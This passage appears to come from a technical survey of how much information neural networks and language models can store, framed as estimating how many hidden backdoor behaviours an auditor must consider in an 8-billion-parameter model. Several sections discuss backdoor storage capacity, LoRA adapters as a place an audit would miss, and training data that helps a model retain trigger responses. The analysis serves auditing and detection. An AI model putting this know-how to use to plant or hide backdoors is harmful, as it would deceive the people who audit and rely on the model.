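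For very small f, the load grows roughly as 1/(2f ln(1/f)), so the number of triggers per weight falls as 1/(2 ln(1/f)). The stored information approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per weight. These approximations improve very slowly as f shrinks. When f is one in a million, they give 36,200 examples per weight instead of 50,700, and 28 weights per trigger instead of 20. When f is one in a billion, the stored information is still about 0.98 bits per weight. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) likewise finds that the upper limit on information falls only slowly as patterns become sparser. It also finds that simple learning rules, which strengthen connections between neurons that are active together, reach this limit only as the active fraction goes to zero, and fall well short of it at the levels of activity found in brains.

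Requiring a margin increases the number of weights needed per rare trigger, but by a smaller factor than when labels are balanced. If one example in a million is a trigger and every example must have a margin of 1, the same calculation gives about 40 weights per trigger, twice as many as without a margin. With balanced labels, the same margin nearly quadruples the number of weights needed.

Gardner's early result concerned patterns that served as both inputs and outputs, so it did not show whether input bias or output bias raised the capacity. *The cell spectrum of perceptrons with biased patterns* (Berg and Engel, 1997) treats the two separately. If the outputs are balanced, biased inputs make no difference. If the outputs are biased, capacity rises with the output bias, and the size of the input bias doesn't matter as long as it isn't zero. The inputs need some bias because the unit in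 the paper has no adjustable threshold. When the inputs share a bias, small shifts in all the weights together act as a threshold. With unbiased inputs and no threshold, the unit cannot deviate on only a small share of the examples. The gain therefore comes from the rarity of the triggers, and it is also possible in a language model whose neurons have thresholds or any constant signal among their inputs.

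### Weights with only two values

Gardner's formula allows weights of unlimited precision. At the opposite extreme, each weight can only be +1 or −1. N such weights hold N bits, so by the counting limit they can store at most N arbitrary yes/no labels, or one example per weight. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method to predict a capacity of about 0.833 examples per weight.

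Gardner's criterion puts capacity at the load where the overlap between working settings reaches 1. For binary weights, this gives 4/π, or about 1.27, which exceeds the counting limit. Krauth and Mézard instead used the load at which the typical number of working settings falls to one. The overlap at that load is only about 0.564, so two working settings just below capacity typically still differ in about 22% of their weights.

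Proving the prediction took more than three decades. The average number of solutions, 2^(N−p), is misleading in the same way as the average volume. For 1,000 weights and 900 examples, the average is 2¹⁰⁰, yet a typical set of examples has no solution. Solutions can also form many separate clusters, so the proofs for real-valued weights don't carry over. Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that the capacity is at least the predicted value, provided that a certain function of one variable is negative where the proof requires it. Huang proved the matching upper limit in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024), under a similar condition on a function of two variables. Ordinary numerical calculations supported both conditions but could not prove them. Shmalo verified both conditions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*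 (2026) using interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks a guaranteed range for every number. This completed the proof and placed the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

Alongside the proofs, researchers have continued to publish derivations that explain the formula. In *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) recover the formulas of Gardner and of Krauth and Mézard by building up the system in layers, much as Mézard built it up one part at a time.

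Binary weights store 0.83 bits of labels per bit of weight, compared with at most 0.125 for 16-bit weights. This suggests that reducing the precision of a model's weights need not reduce the number of behaviours it can hold by the same proportion.

A capacity result shows that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, prove that typical solutions with binary weights are isolated at every positive load: changing fewer than a fixed fraction of the weights breaks at least one stored example. Solutions with very many close neighbours are exponentially rare. An algorithm that improves the weights by small steps therefore can't move from one typical solution to another without making mistakes on the way, and in practice may store fewer examples than the capacity allows.

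### Allowing some errors

A backdoor doesn't have to work every time. In 1988 Gardner and Bernard Derrida extended the method to allow mistakes, and calculated the fewest that any weight setting could make. Mézard uses the same approach, which treats the number of mistakes as the energy of a physical system and looks for the state with the lowest energy.

With real-valued weights, balanced labels and no margin, the replica-symmetric calculation can be interpreted as correcting the examples with small shortfalls and leaving those with the largest shortfalls misclassified. Allowing mistakes on 1% of the examples raises the capacity from 2 to about 2.34 examples per weight, 5% raises it to 3.57, and 10% to 5.71. These figures are too high because replica symmetry fails. Different weight settings can misclassify different examples, so the working settings no longer form a convex set.

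When triggers are rare, the overall error rate is a poor measure of how much hidden behaviour a unit has stored. If one input in a million is a trigger, a unit that never deviates is wrong on only one input in a million, even though it has stored no hidden behaviour. The calculation therefore has to count failures among the triggers alone. If a tenth of the triggers may fail, it gives about 18 weights per working trigger, compared with just under 20 when all of them must work. Unreliable backdoors therefore need nearly as many weights per working trigger as reliable ones.

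### Networks with more than one layer

Much of the replica work on layered networks concerns the committee machine, which has one hidden layer of threshold units and outputs their majority vote. Each hidden unit receives a separate share of the inputs in the tree-like version and all of the inputs in the fully connected version. *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks* (2024) reviews this work, from calculations in the 1990s to recent ones for tree-like networks with rectified linear units, and extends the method to fully connected networks with other kinds of unit.

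Cover's count gives a rigorous ceiling to compare with the replica results. If K hidden units share W weights equally, each has W/K weights and can label p inputs in at most C(p, W/K) ways. The whole network can therefore produce at most C(p, W/K)ᴷ labellings, and this number must reach about 2ᵖ for the network to fit typical random labels. In large networks, the ceiling is 2 examples per weight for one hidden unit, 5.4 for three, 11.6 for 100 and 19 for 10,000. It allows a committee to fit more examples per weight than a single unit, but grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of hidden units.

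For a tree-like committee of three, the replica-symmetric prediction is about 4.03 examples per weight, and the shortfall argument gives the same number. If only one of the three units votes correctly, only one of the other two needs to change, and it can be whichever is closer to changing its vote. Storing an example therefore requires less correction than it would for a single unit. *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024) reports that the replica-symmetric predictions for committees of this kind are proven upper limits for any number of hidden units, so the true capacity for three units is at most about 4.03 and may be lower.

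*Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks* (2024) reports that replica symmetry clearly fails in very wide committees, where its predictions exceed a rigorous limit of the kind that Cover's count provides. Physicists removed the contradiction by letting pairs of replicas have two different overlaps, a high one for solutions in the same cluster and a low one for solutions in different clusters. This first step of "replica symmetry breaking" lowers the predicted capacity. An auditor can rely on the proven upper limits for these networks, but the more exact values are well-supported predictions rather than proven results. Both apply to shallow networks that store random yes/no labels, which are very different from a language model choosing among 50,000 tokens.

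### Random inputs and real prompts

Some of the simplifications about random inputs are harmless. Shmalo's result for binary weights holds whether the input numbers follow a bell curve or are just +1 and −1, and mathematicians have proved that many other distributions give the same capacity. But the inputs must be independent of one another. Prompts don't meet this condition because they share words, topics and phrasing, and a hidden behaviour usually depends on those features.

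*Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* calculates how capacity changes when inputs come in similar pairs. If the two inputs in each pair are almost identical and have the same label, storing one nearly always stores the other, so the capacity rises from 2 examples per weight to 4. If they have opposite labels, like a password and the same password with one character wrong, the unit's boundary has to pass between them, which uses up one degree of freedom per pair. For a unit with N weights and p examples in p/2 pairs, that leaves N − p/2 weights to set which member of each pair falls on which side. Those weights can do this for at most 2(N − p/2) pairs. There are p/2 pairs, so p can be at most 4N/3, and the capacity falls to 1.33 examples per weight.

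If a coin toss decides each label separately, half of the pairs have matching labels and half have different ones, so each example needs exactly half a weight on average. This gives the original capacity of 2, as Cover's theorem requires. Similarity between inputs therefore changes the capacity only when the labels are related to it, and in hidden behaviours they usually are. A backdoor that must respond to one exact string and ignore every near miss needs more weights than the random-pattern figure suggests. A behaviour that covers a whole topic can need far fewer, since its prompts resemble one another and share a label.

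## Memorization bounds for deep networks and transformers

Gardner's method describes typical behaviour on random inputs, mostly for networks with one or two layers. Auditors face networks with dozens of layers and triggers that someone may have chosen deliberately. Two kinds of theorem cover deep networks without assuming random inputs.

The VC dimension, given earlier for a single threshold unit, is the size of the largest set of inputs that a network design can label in every possible way. A design with a VC dimension of 1,000 can do this for at least one set of 1,000 inputs, but possibly not for every such set. A memorization theorem covers every set of inputs that meets a stated condition, such as no two inputs lying too close together.

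For a single threshold unit, the two coincide when the inputs are in general position, because Cover's count is the same for every such set of inputs. But a multilayer network's capacity can vary between such sets, according to a 1989 observation by Mitchison and Durbin that Vershynin (2020) quotes in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and Rectified Linear Unit Activations*.

A network architecture's VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs it can label in every possible way. Memorizing every set of a given size requires being able to do this for all sets of that size, so an upper bound on the VC dimension also limits memorization.

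### Why depth raises the VC dimension

Let d(W, L) be the largest VC dimension of any network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) with W parameters in L layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that there are constants c and C for which

c × WL log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C × WL log W.

For ReLU networks of practical proportions, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor. These networks can memorize labels for many more inputs than they have parameters, and the excess grows with the number of layers. For networks of threshold units, the bound is of order W log W, where W is the number of parameters, regardless of the number of layers.

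The lower bound comes from bit extraction, in which a single weight holds a long string of answers. Suppose each input names a row and a column of a table, and every cell holds an arbitrary yes or no. The network has one weight for each row, and the binary digits of that weight are the answers in the row. The first layer selects the right weight, and later layers extract its digits a few at a time until they reach the one for the named column. For a table with a million rows and 100 columns, the paper's formulas give a network with 103 layers and about 1.01 million parameters. Its VC dimension is at least 100 million, or nearly 99 answers per parameter. Extracting more digits takes more layers, so a deeper network can use longer weights. A network made only of threshold units can't do this, because each unit outputs only a yes or a no, and the remaining digits are lost.

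The proof of the upper bound explains the factor L in another way. For a fixed set of inputs, the possible weight settings fall into regions within which no unit crosses its threshold on any input. In a threshold network, the earlier units have constant outputs within a region, so a unit's total depends only on the weights directly attached to it. In a ReLU network, the total also depends on all the weights in earlier layers, so each weight is counted again at every later layer, and weights near the input are counted most often. The bound depends on an "effective depth", which is about half of L when all layers have the same number of weights.

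### From one parameter per example to the square root

Triggers don't usually come arranged in a table, so an auditor also needs results for inputs that weren't chosen to suit the network. Eric Baum proved an early result of this kind in 1988, for threshold networks with one hidden layer. If each example is a list of n numbers and the examples are in general position, p/n hidden units (rounded up) can memorize any p yes/no labels. Each unit handles its own batch of n examples. A flat boundary can pass through any n points in n-dimensional space, and general position ensures that it misses all the others. For a million examples of 4,096 numbers each, this takes 245 hidden units with about a million weights in total, or about one weight per example.

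Baum asked whether a deeper network could memorize p examples with only about √p neurons, and so roughly p connections. Three decades later, Vershynin gave a nearly complete answer by proving that a deep network of threshold units, ReLUs or a mixture can memorize p examples if it has at least a constant times p(log p)⁵ connections beyond the second layer. The inputs must be vectors of length 1, separated by a minimum distance that shrinks slowly as the layers widen, and no layer may be extremely narrow.

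Vershynin's construction gives the early layers random weights and high thresholds, so each input activates only a few units, and even fairly similar inputs activate mostly different ones. After two such layers, the patterns of activity are almost perpendicular, and a final unit can give them any labels. Threshold networks need some separation between inputs. If all the examples lie on one line, a first layer of m threshold units can cut that line in at most m places, so the later layers receive at most m + 1 distinct patterns.

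The logarithmic factor in this theorem, (ln p)⁵, is large, at about 16 million for a trillion examples. The theorem shows that the number of examples grows roughly in line with the number of connections, but it isn't useful for calculating how large a particular network must be.

Vardi and colleagues then showed that a ReLU network can memorize p examples with about √(p log p) parameters, apart from constant factors, which improved on an earlier result of about p^(2/3). The inputs must have a limited length and lie at least a distance δ apart, and each may contain at most about √p numbers. The length limit and δ affect the size of the network only logarithmically.

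The network is 12 units wide and very deep, and it works in three stages:

1. It projects all the examples onto a line, scaled so that they land at least 2 apart.
2. It divides the line into about √(p log p) intervals, each containing about √(p/log p) examples. For each interval, its weights include two enormous whole numbers. One strings together the positions of the examples in that interval, and the other strings together their labels.
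3. It uses bit extraction to read off the stored positions one at a time and compare each with the position of the current input. When it finds a match, it outputs the corresponding label.

The VC bound implies that a ReLU network needs at least about √p parameters to memorize p examples with arbitrary labels. So when inputs are reasonably far apart, memorizing any set of p examples takes hardly more parameters than fitting arbitrary labels to the easiest set of p inputs.

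The separation condition is necessary here too. A 1997 theorem by Eduardo Sontag implies that a network able to memorize any p distinct points needs at least (p − 1)/2 parameters. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) shows that the saving also disappears if a ReLU network must memorize every set of p points at least δ apart, where δ is smaller than e^(−cp) for a certain constant c. Such a network needs at least p/6 parameters. The proof places pairs of neighbouring points with opposite labels on a very fine grid. As the grid gets finer, the number of ways to arrange the pairs eventually exceeds the number of patterns a small network can produce. Prompts are never this close together. For a trillion examples, the distance would be far too small for any 16-bit number to express.

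### Memorization in transformers

The example model, like most large language models, is a transformer. It alternates feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The same weights process every position, so a longer prompt doesn't require more parameters.

*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) extends the square-root result to transformers. A transformer with a single attention layer can memorize one label for each of p prompts with about √p parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, but not with substantially fewer. Prompt length has almost no effect on the number of parameters needed.

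Two conditions apply. First, any two token vectors must be identical or at least a fixed distance apart, which is always true for a fixed vocabulary. Second, two prompts with the same tokens in a different order must have the same label if they end with the same token, because this transformer has no information about position. Language models usually add position information to their token vectors, which removes the second condition.

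In the construction, a feed-forward network first turns each token into a number, with the numbers set so that different prompts have different averages. The attention layer computes the average for the prompt, and a second feed-forward network uses it to look up the label by the method of Vardi and colleagues. If every token in an n-token prompt needs its own label, the number of parameters rises to about √(np). Kajitsuka and Sato's proof that this many are necessary covers only "hard" attention, which uses just the highest-scoring tokens. The softmax attention in real models uses all the tokens and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

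*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies a simpler kind of storage that uses about one parameter per association, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Each input and output has a random vector of length 1. To store an association, the construction multiplies every entry of the output's vector by every entry of the input's vector and adds the resulting grid to a matrix of weights. Multiplying the matrix by an input's vector then gives the vector of the correct output, plus noise from the other associations.

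For example, if the vectors have 4,096 entries and the matrix stores 100,000 associations, the correct output scores about 1, while the scores of wrong outputs vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The noise stays low enough to identify the correct output until the number of associations approaches the number of weights (about 16.8 million here) divided by a logarithmic factor. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular instead of random, the same matrix could store only 4,096 associations. The simplest version requires every input to have a different output.

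A one-layer transformer can use such memories to store facts. Given a prompt that contains a country, the word "capital" and irrelevant tokens, its attention layer picks out the two relevant tokens. Either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights can then supply the answer, if there are enough of them.

In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that the VC dimension of transformers with hard attention is at most of order LW log(TW) for prompts of T tokens, with a nearly matching lower bound. This is the ReLU formula with W multiplied by the prompt length inside the logarithm. Longer prompts raise the VC dimension slightly because a prompt can list possible sets of answers. A weight then only has to select one of T positions in the list, which supplies log₂ T answers.

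Softmax attention is harder to analyse because it contains exponential functions, for which the known bounds are much weaker. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, prove that the VC dimension of a softmax transformer of fixed size grows no faster than the fourth power of the prompt length. They also show that, even with unlimited precision, such a transformer can read the digits of an input number only up to some position, which is subject to the same limit on growth. The constants in these bounds depend on the architecture, so the result doesn't give a figure for the example model.

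### A trillion examples in parameters and in bits

According to the square-root theorems, about a million parameters are enough to memorize 10¹² yes/no labels if the weights can be any length. Those labels have 2 to the power 10¹² possible patterns, so by the counting limit the weights need at least 10¹² bits in total, or 125 gigabytes, to distinguish them. That is an average of a million bits per parameter, so 16-bit weights, which would provide only 16 million bits in total, are far too short.

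The actual construction uses even more. It divides the trillion examples into about 6.3 million intervals of 158,000 examples each, so every whole number that stores labels is at least 158,000 bits long. The numbers that store positions are longer, because each position takes about 90 bits if each input has 4,096 entries, a length of at most 1 and a distance of at least 1 from every other input. The positions alone then take about 9 × 10¹³ bits. The construction uses fewer parameters, but each is so long that it saves no storage.

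Vardi and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. Memorizing p examples with p^(1−ε) parameters, where ε is between 0 and ½, requires about p^ε bits per weight, and that many bits are enough up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the fewest parameters the counting limit allows for 10¹² yes/no labels.

| Bits per weight | Fewest parameters | Size relative to the example model |
|---|---|---|
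| 1,000,000 | 1 million | 1/8,000 |
| 16 | 62.5 billion | 7.8 times |
| 4 | 250 billion | 31 times |

The example model can therefore hold at most 128 billion arbitrary yes/no labels with 16-bit weights, and at most 32 billion with 4-bit weights. For five-token triggers with a million possible responses, the maximum falls from 1.9 billion backdoors to about 450 million. The number the model can hold in practice may fall by less, because a 16-bit model may not use all of its bits.

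Limited depth also removes most of the saving in parameters. The square-root network for a trillion examples would have millions of layers. If a network is limited to L layers, the construction by Vardi and colleagues splits the examples among many smaller networks that run side by side, and needs about p/L parameters. For a trillion examples and 32 layers, that is about 31 billion parameters of roughly 32 bits each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

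Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, prove that transformers with fixed precision also need a number of parameters roughly proportional to p, if the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length stay fixed. The same holds when the transformer writes out intermediate steps before it answers (chain of thought). These steps can help a model carry out a calculation, but they don't increase the number of arbitrary answers it can store. The counting limit leads to the same conclusion, because the extra steps add no bits to the weights.

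### Which bound to use

For an existing model, the auditor knows how many bits the weights occupy, so the counting limit is the right ceiling on the number of arbitrary behaviours. With weights this short, the VC bound is much looser, because it depends on the model's architecture and ignores the precision of its weights. If the example model had 32 layers, WL log₂ W would be about 8.4 trillion before multiplying by the unknown constant, which is 66 times the 128 billion labels that the model's bits allow.

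The VC bound is useful when the precision is unknown or unlimited. It also determines, up to constant factors, how many random examples it takes to learn a network's answers on most other inputs. Christiano and colleagues use the bound to analyze backdoor detection.

Memorization theorems show whether someone could build a network that gives a chosen response to each input on a list. They don't by themselves show that the network would behave normally on other inputs. For example, a network that deviates on every input would meet the requirement for any list of triggers. An auditor who uses such a theorem to estimate the number of possible backdoors must therefore also check how the network behaves on inputs that aren't on the list. Kajitsuka and Sato show that a feed-forward network can output zero on further specified inputs without many more parameters.

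A common mistake is to quote a number of parameters without their precision. A million parameters can memorize a trillion examples if each weight has a million bits, but a million 16-bit weights can hold at most 16 million arbitrary yes/no labels. The results also depend on which parameters are counted. Nichani and colleagues leave out the token vectors, arguing that a larger network would share them among many tasks. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), the number of parameters outside the token vectors grows much more slowly than the number of memorized facts, but the larger models store only about two bits per parameter when the token vectors are included.

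Training may not find the weights that an existence proof shows to exist. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training methods can memorize examples with far fewer parameters than examples. Nichani and colleagues consider the square-root constructions unwieldy, and note that networks can't learn them if the weights have low precision. But a single step of gradient descent, the standard training method, produces their own matrix, and a version with low-precision weights also works.

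A failure in training also doesn't prove that a network has no more capacity. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent may miss the best weights, so the capacity they measured is only a lower bound. An attacker who can edit weights directly doesn't have to rely on training, so a guarantee against such an attacker has to use the upper bound set by the number of bits in the weights, even if no known training method comes close to it.

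## How much trained language models have been measured to store

A trained language model uses only part of the storage its weights provide. Researchers measure this by training a model on data whose information content is known, then calculating from the model's predictions how much of that information it has stored. Most results fall between 0.8 and 4 bits per parameter, whereas each parameter of the example model occupies 16 bits.

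### From predictions to stored bits

The calculation relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, a coding scheme that uses the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits to record the token. For a token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, a model with no information about it can only give each possibility the same probability, so recording the token takes 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, recording it takes 1 bit, and the other 10 bits must be in the weights.

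Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only if it has stored them. This method would not work with ordinary text, because a model can predict much of a new sentence from grammar and general knowledge.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, for a million steps each. They added up the bits each model saved across its training sequences, then repeated the experiment with larger datasets. The total grows with the data at first, because a model memorizes nearly all of a small dataset, and then levels off. This plateau is the model's capacity for arbitrary information, and it rises in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper's 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps that figure.

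Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised the capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, the models therefore stored about 22% of what the counting limit allows.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and 32-bit weights. Each 64-token sequence carried 704 bits. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences that the model had never seen, and found less than a quarter of a bit stored per sequence. The model had earlier learned English from Wikipedia articles, but nothing in the later training required it to keep that ability, so the 3.95 bits per parameter were not necessarily spare capacity in a working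 language model.

That paper is mainly about LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a finished model and often share as separate files. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per added parameter. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, with 40 million added parameters, could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. An audit of the original model would miss anything stored in the adapter.

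### Facts and the number of times a model sees them

Unlike random tokens, facts usually reach a model in many different wordings, and the model has to answer questions about them as well as repeat them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this kind of storage with biographies of invented people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Apart from the name, these details carried 47.6 bits per person. The calculation counted only the names and details, so predicting stock phrases such as "was born on" did not increase a model's measured storage.

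After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models, which ranged from 1 million to 500 million parameters, stored a peak of slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. They learned nearly all of a dataset if it needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Removing every feed-forward layer barely changed the peak.

With only 100 exposures per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and the network's design began to affect storage. Models built like GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as those built like Meta's LLaMA, and removing the feed-forward layers reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5.

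A model with spare capacity can store a single item after far fewer exposures than these experiments used in trying to fill models. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large transformers can memorize a random binary sequence after seeing it once, and that training on other random sequences reduces the number of presentations a new one needs.

Tan and colleagues tested something closer to a backdoor. They trained an adapter on a 500-million-parameter model, making three passes over 2,000 ordinary examples with invented eight-digit codes hidden among them. Each code contained 26.4 bits. On average, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of a code that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

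That was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers. They also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. With GRPO, the model stored none of the codes, because it never produced the right one by chance and so never received a reward. An arbitrary password is therefore more likely to enter a model through written examples than through rewards. Reinforcement learning can still strengthen behaviours that the model already shows occasionally.

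### Why the figures differ

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues and found a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each example consisted of four random tokens and one random label with 115 possible values, so it gave the model less than 7 bits to store. Training also discouraged memorization by randomly switching off a fifth of the activity in the feed-forward layers and constantly shrinking the weights. The scoring was stricter too, because it subtracts bits for confident mistakes, while the other random-token experiments count a badly predicted sequence as zero. Song and Ye needed a figure that matched their experiments on how models learn rules, and they don't present it as an upper limit.

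How much a model can store also depends on how accurately it must recall the data. When Tan and colleagues trained a small adapter on 800 random sequences, it stored 98% of the information, or about 1 bit per added parameter. With 1,600 sequences it stored 93%, or 1.9 bits per parameter, and with 3,200 it stored 54%, or 2.2 bits. A backdoor that must produce an exact response needs better recall than the 54% behind the highest figure, so a model can reliably store somewhat less than its measured capacity.

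Unlike a model trained on random tokens, a model that learns the biographies also has to learn the sentences around the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found slightly lower storage when each person had only one fixed biography. They attribute the difference to models memorizing the structure of the sentences, which their calculation doesn't count.

### When the width grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts

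All these measurements imply that storing twice as many facts takes about twice as many parameters. In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues reported what looks like a far better rate. Their facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", with the last item chosen at random, and each entity and relation had its own token. For each dataset, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li used.

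Across 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width d needed for F facts closely followed

d = 2.756 × ln(F + 80.6) − 10.09.

The average width rose only from 3.3 to 19 as the number of facts increased about 1,100-fold. Statistical tests rejected both a linear and a power-law relationship between the two.

The explanation is the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, each worth 14 bits because it had 16,640 possible answers, for a total of about 700,000 bits. The network that memorized it had only 4,617 weights outside the table. Even at 32 bits each, those weights could hold at most 148,000 bits, so at least 550,000 bits must have been in the table. The table had 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or about 316,000 parameters, which was 99% of the model. Dividing the 700,000 bits by all the model's parameters gives 2.18 bits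 per parameter.

The datasets had three relations, so every three additional facts added a new entity and a new row to the table. The number of parameters therefore grew about as fast as the amount of information. With 1,560 facts or more, the whole model stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, similar to the result for the biographies.

A further experiment shows that this also holds for smaller tables. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced 9,216 entities with one relation by 96 entities with 96 relations. The vocabulary shrank 48-fold, and the width needed rose from 6 to 45. The table's share of the parameters fell from 99% to 26%, but storage across all parameters changed much less, from 2.17 to 1.81 bits per parameter. Adding layers gives a similar result. At a fixed width of 8, one layer could memorize 730 facts and 16 layers could memorize 4,850,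 which is about 2.0 and 1.9 bits per parameter, counting every parameter.

The logarithmic rule therefore does not conflict with linear capacity, and it doesn't apply to the example model, whose vocabulary is fixed at 50,000 tokens. If that model had a width of 4,096, the formula would give it room for about 10⁶⁴⁷ facts, but only if its vocabulary had about a third that many tokens. With 50,000 tokens, its embedding table would have 205 million parameters, less than 3% of the model's total.

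The study shows how much careful training matters. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of weights needed outside the table grew faster than the number of facts.

### A working range for the example model

The table below scales each result up to 8 billion parameters.

| Source | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Bits in 8 billion parameters |
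|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit weights | 3.95 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled | 2.0 to 2.2 | 1.6 to 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, memorization discouraged | 0.785 | 6.3 × 10⁹ |
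| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, weights reduced to 4 bits | 0.7 | 5.6 × 10⁹ |

A reasonable estimate of how much the example model can store is 8 × 10⁹ to 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 1 to 3.6 gigabytes. The lower figure applies to facts that appeared about a hundred times in training, and the upper figure to a model whose training was devoted entirely to memorization. For an attacker who sets the weights directly, the limit is still the full 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits.

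Developers often reduce the precision of a finished model's weights to make it cheaper to run. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing the weights from 16 to 8 bits each lost almost no stored knowledge, even in models already storing as much as they could. Reducing them to 4 bits cut capacity by about two thirds, from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, while the size of the weights fell by three quarters. They rounded the weights after training, and other methods of reducing precision may lose less.

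Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but an auditor estimating how much such a model can store should count all its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Ordinary models with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much.

The biggest uncertainty is whether these measurements hold for larger models. The random-token models that Morris and colleagues trained had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to the example model requires a 400-fold extrapolation. The biography models reached 500 million parameters, a sixteenth of the example model's size. Larger tests require a lot of computation; one run with 10 million biographies took 8.5 days on 64 graphics processors. The results vary little with size within the tested range, which is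 a good reason to extrapolate, but nobody has checked by training an 8-billion-parameter model to its storage limit.

Indirect evidence comes from attempts to estimate the size of closed models, whose developers don't publish parameter counts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, reasoning that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact and must have stored it to answer correctly. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's size. Li then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

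The 90% interval for these estimates extends about threefold in each direction, so a score that suggests 300 billion parameters has a range of about 100 to 900 billion. For an auditor who knows only this estimate, the model's capacity therefore spans a ninefold range, even with a fixed figure for bits per parameter. A model that refuses to answer some questions will also look smaller than it is.

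The calibration shows that factual knowledge keeps increasing with size well beyond 8 billion parameters. It shows no clear improvement in that knowledge over time among models of the same size, even though newer small models reason much better. Li concludes that better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. But a quiz score doesn't measure how many bits a model stores, so it can't confirm that large models store 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter.

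### Competition for space

Hidden behaviours share a model's storage capacity with grammar, facts and skills. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, the example model could hold 16 billion bits, so that knowledge could fill most of its capacity. Training data is usually much larger. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and each added one bit of new information, the data would contain about 350 times as much information as the example model could hold even at 3.6 bits per parameter.

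In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on data in which seven of every eight tokens were junk. After seeing each useful fact 100 times, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than one that saw the same facts 100 times with no junk. With 1,000 exposures amid the junk, the shortfall was only 1.3-fold. A model trained on a large body of text may therefore store little of an arbitrary behaviour that appears rarely, though it can retain one that appears often.

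The 20-fold loss also shrank, to twofold, when every useful passage began with the same special token, even though nothing in the training data explained the token. A backdoor's trigger could mark its training examples in a similar way and help the model store them despite competing text, but the experiment didn't test backdoors.

When Morris and colleagues trained language models on ordinary text, the models memorized particular passages until their capacity was full. With still larger datasets, the models memorized less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns. A general pattern is a better use of limited capacity than a memorized passage because it improves predictions on many examples instead of only one.

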